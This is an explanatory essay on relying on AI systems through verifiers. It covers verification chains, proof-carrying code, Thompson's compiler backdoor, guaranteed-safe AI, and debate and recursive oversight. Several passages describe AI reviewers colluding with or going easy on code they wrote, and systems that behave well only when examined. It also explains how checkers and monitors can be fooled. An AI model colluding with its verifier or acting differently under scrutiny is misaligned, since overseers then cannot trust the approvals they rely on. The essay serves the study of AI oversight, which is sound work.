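# Trusting an AI system through its verifier: how errors and collusion pass along a chain of verification

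## What it means to trust a system through its verifier

People and institutions often have to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that they cannot examine themselves. It may be too large or too fast, its owner may keep it secret, or its output may require expertise they lack. A common response is to have a second system or body examine it and then act on the verdict, as shareholders do with auditors. The problem is to determine when confidence in the examiner justifies relying on the AI system.

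Trusting a system through its verifier involves three parties. The overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on the subject system, which it cannot inspect. The verifier examines the subject system, or evidence about it, and accepts or rejects the system. Often the overseer cannot fully inspect the verifier either and relies on something else that gives grounds for trusting it. The result is a verification chain, in which each link gives grounds for trusting the next and the overseer examines only the first.

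In an everyday case from software development, a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug. The agent changes thirty files. A second model reads and approves the changes, and the developer merges them into the product without reading them. The developer is the overseer, the agent is the subject system, and the second model is the verifier.

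Surveys differ on how often developers rely on AI to review AI-written code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 12% said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code, though 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. The 12% and 47% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the second survey asked about organizations rather than personal practice and was sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools.

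Public records give a third measure. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and found at least one AI review on 8.8% of them. The data don't show whether humans also reviewed those pull requests.

Some teams have gone further. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a workflow in which human review of pull requests is optional and an agent revises its change until every agent reviewer approves it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Anthropic's coding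 tool Claude Code, and that the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. An overseer in that position can rely on little besides the verifier's verdicts.

### Trusting someone's work and trusting their recommendation

A relation is transitive if it passes along a chain. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi object that writers too often apply this simple mathematical property to trust, which is a much more complex notion.

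*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) sets out when trust can pass along a chain. In its example, Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who recommends a mechanic called Eric. Bob trusts Eric to do the repair itself, which is functional trust. Alice trusts Bob to recommend someone who can do it, which is referral trust. Alice can derive trust in Eric only if the last link in the chain is functional and every earlier link is referral. Each earlier link must also cover whatever Eric is trusted to do. If Alice trusts Bob to mind her child and Bob trusts Eric to fix his car, she can't derive trust in Eric to mind her child, or even to fix her car.

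A developer who merges a change because a second model approved it needs referral trust in that model. The evidence for that trust is how well the model's past approvals have separated good changes from bad ones, not how well it writes code.

Matching scopes are still not enough. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob honestly recommends his garage to Alice because it has given him excellent service. But Carol, who runs the garage, treats Bob well because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets an inferior deal. Bob's experience was real, but it showed only how Carol treats him. Similarly, a subject system that behaves well whenever a verifier is examining it, and differently in ordinary use, would mislead an honest and competent verifier.

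Christianson also gives a more formal argument, which treats trust as a rule of inference: if Alice believes that Bob asserts X, then Alice believes X. The rule combines trust in Bob's honesty (if he asserts X, he believes X) with trust in his competence (if he believes X, then X). Now suppose Carol tells Alice X, and Alice knows that Bob trusts Carol. Alice might reason that Bob would believe X if he heard it, that Bob is competent, and that X is therefore true. This reasoning fails because it assumes that Carol's words mean the same thing to Bob as to Alice. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a back-up key for Bob. Facing a shutdown, she asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of digits. Bob knows from this that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice does not know what they had arranged, so she now believes something false, even though Bob has not betrayed her.

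Overseers can make the same mistake with verdicts from automated reviewers. A reviewer may report "no issues found" after reading only the changed lines or looking only for certain classes of bug. An overseer who takes this to mean "safe to deploy" is assuming that whatever the reviewer didn't check is also safe.

Reliance does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob for a security certificate and Bob relies on Carol to run the tests, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Christianson uses trust more narrowly, to mean taking someone's word while exposed to damage if the word is bad. If the tests are public and Alice has the skill to repeat them, she can rely on Carol's work without trusting Carol. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, had earlier warned about systems in which Bob can add to Alice's trust assumptions without her consent or knowledge.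 A review service that replaces its underlying model without notice does this to every developer who merges on its approval. Exposure therefore passes down a verification chain automatically, without the grounds for accepting it. In the survey that Kerner reported, 48% of respondents held the person who requested a change accountable for it in production even when one AI wrote it, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it.

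Longer chains make the problem worse. Jøsang argues that Alice's derived trust in the mechanic can be no stronger than the last recommender's, and that recommendations should be based on first-hand experience, never on other recommendations. Otherwise, a single observation can be repeated and mistaken for several.

### Five conditions

Inspecting only the verifier is enough when all of the following hold. Each comes with an example of its failure in the code-review case.

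1. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts something that breaks the stated requirement. Failure: the reviewing model approves a change containing the very kind of security hole it had instructions to find.
2. Its specification, the exact statement of what it checks, captures what the overseer wants. Failure: every test passes, and no test covers the case that customers depend on.
3. There is a binding between verdict and use, a guarantee that what the verifier examined is the same thing the overseer later runs. Failure: the agent adds one more edit after the approval.
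4. The verifier does not share the subject system's faults. Failure: both models learned the same wrong belief about a library, so one writes the bug and the other reads past it.
5. The verifier has no reason or disposition to collude, that is, to act together with the subject system against the overseer's interest. Failure: the reviewer goes easy on code that it recognizes as its own.

If acceptance guarantees that an object meets the specification (soundness), meeting the specification guarantees what the overseer wants (the right specification), and the accepted object is the one in use (binding), then the object in use is what the overseer wants. It would not matter how the subject system came about or whether it was hostile. Shared faults and collusion would be harmless, because neither could make a sound verifier wrongly accept an object.

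Verifiers are rarely perfectly sound, so an overseer usually has only an estimate of the false acceptance rate, the share of bad subject systems or outputs that a verifier accepts. That estimate comes from a set of test cases, and it carries over to a new subject system only if the verifier does about as well on that system's faults as it did on the test faults. It doesn't carry over when the verifier shares the subject system's blind spots or colludes with it. If several verifiers have the same weakness, they can all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

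The false acceptance rate, the share of bad items that a verifier accepts, is also easy to misread as the share of accepted items that are bad. Suppose a verifier accepts every good change and 20% of faulty ones. If 100 changes in 1,000 are faulty, it accepts 920, of which 20 (about 2%) are faulty. If 500 are faulty, the same verifier accepts 600, of which 100 (about 17%) are faulty. To estimate how many accepted changes are faulty, the overseer therefore needs some idea of how often the subject system goes wrong. This is difficult because the overseer was relying on the verifier to avoid inspecting that system.

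Specifications tend to fail at the boundary of what they cover. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one kind of agent action with little scrutiny. Such actions include running destructive commands and reading secret files, and their effects may never appear in the code. Even a verifier that checked code flawlessly would miss these actions.

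*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small controlled test of shared faults, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had generated. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model.

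An AI system and its verifier can collude without any agreement to do so. *Self-Attribution Bias*, a 2026 study of ten language models from three families, found that models judged patches more correct when they had written them, though no one had instructed them to cover for themselves. They also approved insecure patches more often, especially when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn. This matters in practice because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that, of 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review, 208,145 had a review from the same product that wrote the code. How much leniency results is unknown, because products with the same name don't necessarily use the same underlying model, let alone share a conversation.

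### Verifiers that follow rules and verifiers that judge

What an overseer can learn by inspecting a verifier depends on how the verifier reaches its verdicts. Some verifiers apply fixed rules to a certificate, which is evidence supplied with a claim so that a verifier can check the claim. In proof-carrying code, for example, a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and a small checker goes through the proof step by step. (In web security, "certificate" has a narrower meaning: a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a site.) The checker can be short because checking a certificate takes no ingenuity, even though producing one may take a great deal.

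A person can inspect a rule-based verifier by reading its program line by line and checking whether any input could make it accept a claim that breaks the rules. If the reading is right, the conclusion holds for every future input, including certificates from a subject system far more capable than the reader. Proof assistants, which mathematicians use to write computer-checked proofs, aim to make this inspection feasible by confining all proof checking to a small part of the program called the kernel.

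The reading must also cover the trusted computing base, which is every part that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the compiler and the processor as well as the checker. Christianson borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which a person in a room with a psychopath shackled to the wall may feel secure but does not trust the psychopath, because certainty has removed the need for trust. Christianson adds that someone who cannot judge the shackles is trusting whoever made them. Rule-based verification likewise moves trust from the subject system to the specification and the machinery underneath the checker, both of which are usually much smaller than the system itself.

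Other verifiers, such as financial auditors and language models reviewing code, exercise judgement. So does the judge in AI debate, a limited human or model that decides between arguments made by stronger systems. An overseer can read an auditor's procedures or a model's instructions, and can find out who pays for the verdicts, but none of this shows how the verifier will decide a hard case. The overseer must instead test the verifier on cases with known answers, as Song did, and count its misses.

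Such a record supports only a forecast, which becomes less reliable as new cases differ more from the old ones. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes unprompted. If the system being checked can learn what the verifier overlooks, it will stop producing typical cases. OpenAI's practice of revising until every reviewer is satisfied also gives a faulty change repeated chances to get through.

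The record can also be wrong. Song audited the session files and found that the original scoring had counted fourteen crashed or unreadable reviews as reviews with no findings. In a live pipeline, the same mistake could count a crashed review as an approval. Many organizations have no record to consult. In the survey that Kerner described, 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said theirs track no code-review metrics.

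Real verifiers often combine the two kinds. According to InfoQ, Meta's RADAR, which PyTorch's reviewer is modelled on, merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language-model review. Running a test suite is mechanical, but deciding whether the tests are the right ones takes judgement. It helps to know which part of such a verifier a decision depends on, because a readable checker does not make an opinion used alongside it any sounder.

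In *AI auditing AI*, Shark raises the familiar objection to all layered checking: if one AI audits another, who audits the auditor? If the verifier is rule-based, this regress can end with a text short enough for people to read. When the verifier uses judgment, the overseer has to rely on its track record and decide how far that record generalizes.

Four kinds of evidence bear on that decision. The first is theory about proof checking, debate, how errors combine across layers of verification, and the incentives to collude. The second is controlled experiments on how well AI verifiers perform and whether they fail together. The third is the records of certificate authorities and proof checkers, which have been in use for decades. The fourth is one detailed investigation in which AI analysts examined other AI agents.

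## Theory: proof-carrying code and the small trusted checker

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a checkable proof of its safety. Few methods come as close to meeting all five conditions for relying on a verifier alone. Later researchers counted how many lines of code must still be trusted.

### A packet filter that comes with its proof

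*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tried proof-carrying code on packet filters. A packet filter is a small program that decides whether an application should receive each packet of data arriving from a network. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). But a faulty or hostile filter there could overwrite any of the machine's memory. The existing defences checked each memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down.

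Necula and Lee call the side that receives the code the code consumer and the side that supplies it the code producer. Here the consumer is the operating system, and its designer is the overseer. The method has four steps.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forward, so it always finishes, and it must leave certain registers (the processor's own storage slots) alone. The policy also includes a precondition, which lists what the operating system guarantees whenever it calls a filter. For example, register r1 holds the packet's address, and the packet is at least 64 bytes long.
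2. The producer writes the filter and derives its verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the filter never breaks the policy. The producer then proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The consumer computes the verification condition again, from the code it has received.
4. The checker tests whether the enclosed proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it is, the operating system loads the filter and runs it with no further checks.

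The program that computes the condition, the condition generator, works backwards from the last instruction. For an instruction that loads a value from address *a* into register *r*, the rule is:

condition(load) = readable(*a*) and condition(next instruction), with the contents of *a* substituted for *r*

Stores have a similar rule with "writable" in place of "readable". At a branch, the condition for each path must hold whenever the program would take that path. The complete verification condition is that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies the first instruction's condition.

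For example, a filter might access memory only once, to load the eight bytes at offset 8 of the packet, which include the packet's type. Its verification condition reduces to the claim that address r1 + 8 is readable whenever the precondition holds. Under the precondition, r1 + *i* is readable if *i* is a non-negative multiple of 8 and less than the packet's length. Since the length is at least 64, offset 8 qualifies and the proof is short. If the filter loaded from offset 64 instead, the claim would be false for a packet of exactly 64 bytes, so a sound logic would contain no proof of it.

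The checker treats each formula as a type and each proof as an expression of that type. To check a proof, it confirms that every part of the expression has the type its position requires, which takes only a few simple rules. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, and they remark that programmers who distrust it could easily write their own. Their four filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. Finding a proof took about five to ten seconds when the prover needed no human help, while checking one took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones. After 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on the network they measured, one filter had saved as much time as its check had taken.

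### Why tampering does not help

Tampering can escape detection only when the altered code still obeys the policy. Suppose an attacker intercepts the filter and changes the offset from 8 to 64. The consumer derives a condition about r1 + 64, but the enclosed proof is about r1 + 8, so the checker rejects the filter. If the attacker alters the proof instead, it becomes either invalid or a proof of some other formula. An attacker who changes the offset to 16 and encloses a correct new proof will get the filter accepted, but that filter is also safe.

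Proof-carrying code meets the binding condition because the consumer computes the formula from the same bytes that it will run. Nobody can change the code between the check and the run, as the coding agent did in the earlier example. A digital signature would show only who supplied the code. An accepted filter also can't rewrite itself afterwards, because filters may write only to the scratch area.

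The producer's honesty and skill no longer matter for safety. Necula and Lee describe their own theorem prover as a toy, but a bug in it could only have produced proofs that the checker rejected. The producer's mistakes can therefore deprive the consumer of useful programs, but they don't compromise safety. The policy covers only memory, registers and termination, so a filter that selects the wrong packets can still pass the check.

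### What the consumer still has to trust

Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the consumer must trust only the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. That policy includes the precondition, the condition generator, and the axioms and rules of the logic. The processor must also behave as the policy's designer assumed.

Even a simple axiom can be wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, adding a number and then subtracting it gives back the original value. On a 64-bit processor, sums wrap around at 2^64, so the rule holds only if the original value fits in a register. Necula and Lee's version of the rule includes that restriction. Without it, a producer might be able to prove false statements about memory addresses, and even a checker with no bugs would accept the proofs.

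An error of this kind occurred in SpecialJ, a compiler from Cedilla Systems that turned Java programs into machine code with proofs. Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found that one of its typing rules was unsound. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, called the fault a major security hole and said it had gone undetected for more than three years.

The rule concerned method calls. A Java object contains a pointer to a table of its methods, the procedures that operate on it. To call a method, the compiled program finds it in the object's table and passes it that same object. League (2003) explains in *Typed compilation of objects* that the object passed must be the one whose table supplied the method, or at least have the same actual class. SpecialJ's types recorded the classes of objects and methods but not this link, so a program could take a method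 from one object and apply it to another.

In League's example, objects of one class hold the address of an array in a slot where objects of a second class hold an ordinary integer. The program takes a method that writes into the array and applies it to an object of the second class. The method then uses the integer, which the attacker chooses, as an address. A hostile producer could have sent such code with a proof that used only rules the consumer had adopted.

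Ordinary use would probably never have exposed the hole, because an honest Java compiler always passes the object it took the method from. So years of correct verdicts on honest programs were weak evidence that verdicts on hostile ones would be correct. Human-checked soundness proofs existed for type systems of this kind, but Appel (2001) notes in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that they tended to cover simplified versions rather than the systems in use.

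### Shrinking the trusted base

Appel's remedy was to remove both the condition generator and the built-in typing rules. The consumer instead starts from higher-order logic (a general logic that can express most modern mathematics), a few axioms of arithmetic, and a description of the processor. The description relates the machine's state before each instruction to its state afterwards. For example, an instruction that adds registers *j* and *k* into register *i* sets *i* to their sum and leaves all other registers and the memory unchanged.

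The safety policy enters by leaving some states without a successor. If an instruction would load from a forbidden address, the description gives no next state, even though the real processor would carry on. A starting state *s* is then safe when:

for every state *t* reachable from *s*, there is a state *u* such that *t* steps to *u*

The producer must prove this about the program itself. The proof may use any typing rules if it also proves each one from the axioms. A producer who tried to use SpecialJ's faulty rule would have had to prove it sound, which is impossible in a consistent logic.

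*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker for Sparc processors that follows this plan and was designed to be as small as possible. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) compares that checker's trusted computing base with that of the system behind SpecialJ.

| Trusted component | SpecialJ system (lines) | Foundational checker (lines) |
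|---|---|---|
| Condition generator | 23,000 | none |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | 803 |
| Interpreter that reconstructs proofs | 800 | none |
| Typing rules taken as axioms | 700 | none |
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | not listed separately | 295 |
| Description of the processor | not listed separately | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | not listed separately | 105 |
| Total | about 26,000 | 2,668 |

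Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the larger base would contain eight or nine such bugs and the smaller one about one. This estimate is rough because careful logicians writing a minimal checker probably make fewer mistakes per line than early browser programmers did. But even the smaller base is too large for us to assume it has no errors.

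About 70% of the foundational base is specification rather than checking code. Appel and colleagues point out that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem, so every definition used to state the theorem needs as much scrutiny as the checker. They could run a proof through two independently written checkers, but they had no second specification to compare with the first.

The smaller base required large proofs. Wu and colleagues report that a safety proof in the early prototype might be 1,000 times as large as the program, which made the system impractical. Their solution adds 366 lines to the trusted base. The producer first sends a set of typing rules with a proof that they are sound. Once the original checker has accepted that proof, the rules serve as a checker for many later programs, each of which needs only a small certificate. *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition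 Generators* (Necula and Schneck, 2003) similarly lets the untrusted producer supply most of the verifier.

In both designs, the consumer relies on a verifier that an adversary may have written. The verification chain can grow without adding much to what the overseer must trust, because each link proves that the next one is sound. Chains like Jøsang's, in which each link only recommends the next, do not have this property.

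Proof-carrying code did not become the standard way to run packet filters. Linux accepts small programs into its kernel through eBPF, a system named after the Berkeley Packet Filter, but those programs arrive without proofs, so the kernel's verifier must determine whether each one is safe. This is convenient for producers, but it puts the difficult analysis inside the trusted base. Gerhorst and Hönig (2025), in *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, call the verifier bug-prone and propose checking each program a second time with a different tool.

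### Beneath the checker

Even someone who reads all 803 lines of C in Appel's checker has not examined the program that runs, because a compiler translates the source into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it compiles without leaving a trace in any source code.

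Thompson's attack alters a compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it inserts both alterations into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious source. Everyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source gets another corrupted compiler, and reading the source of either program doesn't reveal the attack. If the target were a proof checker, the inserted code could make it accept a particular false proof.

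Appel and colleagues take the threat seriously because an adversary who sends proof-carrying code can study the checker and its compiler in advance. They suggest building the checker with several different compilers and running every version on the proof. They also suggest reading the compiled checker, which is about 3,900 Sparc instructions long. They consider reading it tedious but feasible, whereas nobody could do the same for an ordinary Java system.

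David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, tests the suspect compiler directly. Suppose compiler A normally compiles its own source code. The tester first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. This produces a working version of A, though its machine code will differ from the original because T translates differently. The tester then uses this version to compile A's source again. If the original executable contains nothing that is absent from A's source, the second result should match it bit for bit, since both were compiled from the same source by programs that behave like A. A hidden alteration in A would cause a mismatch.

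Wheeler's test requires compilation to be repeatable. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone must still read the source. The second compiler, T, may have bugs or be malicious, as long as it does not contain a matching attack. The method replaces trust in one compiler with the assumption that two compilers don't share a particular fault. It does not check the hardware, and Thompson warned that a well-placed alteration in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect.

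Standard logics can derive any statement from a contradiction, so if the logic is inconsistent, even a flawless checker can accept a proof that an unsafe program is safe. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if a logic is consistent, has axioms that a computer can list, and contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger logic may be able to prove it, but then the stronger logic's consistency is in question.

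Gödel's theorem does not forbid a proof that a checker correctly implements its logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024), for example, reports proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean itself. But something must check those proofs. Appel and colleagues believed that any machine-checked soundness proof for their checker would need a larger trusted base than the checker. Such a proof could add confidence, but it would still depend on a starting assumption.

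For safety policies like these, the only assumption needed about the logic is that it is consistent. If it is, and the description of the machine is right, any program proved safe really is safe. A program that could break the policy would do so after a finite number of steps, and tracing those steps in the logic would prove the program unsafe. If the logic also contained a proof that the program is safe, it would be inconsistent. Mathematicians have used logics of this kind for about a century, so an undiscovered contradiction is a much smaller worry in practice than another faulty rule like SpecialJ's.

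### Extending the method to AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people handle powerful AI in the same way. An AI system would produce the design or program people want, together with a proof that it meets their safety requirements. People would have to trust only the proof checker and would not have to understand the AI, the program or the proof.

The argument for this is the same as for packet filters. Even a highly capable AI could not get a false statement past a correctly implemented checker with a sound logic, but it might well mislead a human reviewer.

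*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The foundational checker has the same structure, with the description of the Sparc processor as its world model and the definition of safety as its specification.

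The general problem is much harder. Appel and colleagues needed 1,465 lines to describe part of a single processor, which engineers had designed to follow a published manual. No such manual exists for an epidemic, an economy or a person whom an AI system might manipulate. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols, and its guarantee applies to the physical world only as far as the proof's model of that world is accurate. For many of the threats people worry about most, such a model would need detail and measurements that nobody can supply.

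In 2014, for example, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change bits in memory locations it never accessed by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of the chip. Each of those reads can satisfy a memory-safety policy. The policy's model treats memory as a table of independent values, but the cells in a real chip are packed closely enough to disturb one another electrically.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. They reply that the certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of claiming certainty. The model may also deliberately allow for more outcomes than can really happen, so that a system that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Appel's checker does something similar when it treats every instruction missing from its description as illegal. This works well for a processor because programs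 can usually do without the missing instructions. In medicine or politics, assuming the worst wherever knowledge is lacking might rule out nearly every useful action.

Another reply is to start with narrow systems, such as the controller of a machine with well-understood physics, and to verify the controller instead of the AI that designed it. This is the most convincing reply because it keeps the specification small enough for people to examine. However, it provides little assurance about a general-purpose AI agent that talks to people and acts on the open internet.

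Supporters also expect AI to help write the world models and specifications, but the parallel with proof-carrying code counts against this. An untrusted system can safely write a proof because the checker will catch any mistake. The checker can't test whether the definitions used to state the theorem capture what people want, so leaving those to an untrusted system is unsafe. If an AI system drafts a world model too large for anyone to read, the overseer is again relying on a system they cannot inspect. AI help with specifications is therefore valuable only to the extent that people can review the result or test it against the world independently of the AI that wrote it.

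Work on the programme continues, and in 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to an effort called Safeguarded AI. Some of the programme's components have advanced more than others. In 1996 Necula and Lee named automating proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to their method, and by 2026 AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs. That makes the original form of proof-carrying code more practical than ever. For example, a developer could require a coding agent to prove that a change never reads another customer's data, provided someone has precisely defined which data that covers. Better proof-writing helps much less with requirements such as "do not manipulate the user", which nobody yet knows how to state precisely.

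## Theory: debate and recursive oversight with a limited judge

Most people can recognise a clear case of manipulation when someone points it out, even without an exact definition. Several proposals for supervising AI depend on this ability. The judge is a person, or a model trained to imitate one, and stronger systems break a hard question into pieces small enough for the judge to decide. The theory behind these proposals began with interactive proofs.

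### Interactive proofs

A proof-carrying program comes with a fixed certificate, whereas in an interactive proof the verifier questions the prover and chooses some of the questions at random. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to the judge, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the judge cannot see the difference.

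Soundness is probabilistic here. A protocol has completeness *c* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with probability at least *c*. It has soundness *s* if no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above *s*.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof, in which a polynomial-time verifier checks the answer by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially long. An amount of time or memory is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and computer scientists treat polynomial-time work as feasible.

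Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result does not carry over to questions that depend on human judgement. Interactive proofs need a mathematically precise task, but human judgement is a black box. A verifier can ask it questions and get answers, but can't rewrite it as a formula. Shamir's theorem is not true in general for computations that can consult a black box.

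A model might draft a contract of 1,000 clauses and claim that a good lawyer would approve every one, when one clause is bad. If the judge can have a lawyer read only three clauses picked at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 0.3%. Questioning the model further doesn't help, because it can keep defending that clause. Shamir's method avoids this problem by translating a mathematical claim into algebra, where a single false step changes almost every value the verifier might ask about. Nobody can translate a lawyer's opinion that way. But a second model with a reason to defeat the first could name the bad clause, and the lawyer would need to read only that one.

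### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a four-step game for training AI systems.

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The agents learn by playing against each other many times. After training, users need only the answer from the second step, because an agent that expects to lose whenever it lies should have learned to answer honestly.

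That hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge would have been confident of Bali after Bob's proposal and of Alaska after Alice's reply.

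The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. A debate follows one path through it. If both agents are strong, each chooses its best move at every branch, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a game and counting the score at the end.

To see how much this adds, replace the human with a polynomial-time procedure *H* that marks statements true or false. Used alone, *H* can answer only the questions in the class P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one agent may offer a solution *x* for *H* to check, the reach grows to NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two opposed agents making many moves, Alice can force a win exactly when this formula is true:

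∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, *H* finally rules for her on question *q*. A textbook theorem shows that every question in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of moves. Optimal debate can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy for human judges. The proof assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power.

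### A debate about prime numbers

Their paper shows how to count prime numbers by debate, and a small example illustrates the narrowing. The question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

The judge asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range. To reach seven she must lie about at least one half, so she says four for 0–7, which is right, and three for 8–15, which is one too many. Bob points to 8–15. Alice splits her three into one for 8–11 and two for 12–15, and Bob points to 12–15. She then claims one for 12–13 and one for 14–15. Bob points to 14–15, and Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She picks 15. The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

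The judge has checked four additions and one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had to challenge a correct count, and the debate would have ended at a number she had described correctly.

Bob won because he knew at every split which half contained the lie. The judge also had to be right about 15. Most later work on debate concerns whether the debater can locate the lie, while the strongest doubts about using debate on powerful AI concern whether the judge will be right at the end.

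### Ladders of assisted overseers

Debate uses an opponent to help the judge. Two other proposals from 2018 use helpers from an earlier round of training.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into smaller ones. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the procedure on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021). A model is first trained to imitate a person doing the small tasks. The person then hands subtasks to that model, and a second model is trained to imitate the whole team. The second model can do alone what a person with helpers could do, so a person assisted by copies of it can take on larger tasks. Repeating the process approximates an ever-larger tree of people working on parts of a problem. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this splitting to the way a debate closes in on a claim that is easy to verify.

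Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains a model on evaluations of its work instead of examples to imitate. To train a model to write novels this way, someone would have to read and score a great many novels. So the developers first train simpler assistants to summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the prose. A person uses these assistants to score the novels, and the developers train the novel-writing model on the scores. They train assistants for harder evaluations in the same way, with help from simpler assistants.

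Each of these methods proceeds in steps. At each step, a person aided by systems from the previous step checks a new system. For the final system to be trustworthy, several things must hold at every step. The helpers must answer honestly and correctly, including on questions where an error would be hard to spot. The person must be able to divide the problem and combine the answers. The assisted judgement must carry over to the new system, even in situations that no overseer examined. Finally, the new system must be honest as a helper as well as good at its task, because the next overseer will rely on its reports. Every system except the last therefore needs what Jøsang calls referral trust.

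Recursive oversight is weaker than a chain of proof-carrying checkers, because each level supplies approval instead of proof. If one level approves a faulty system, the fault becomes part of the overseer for every level above.

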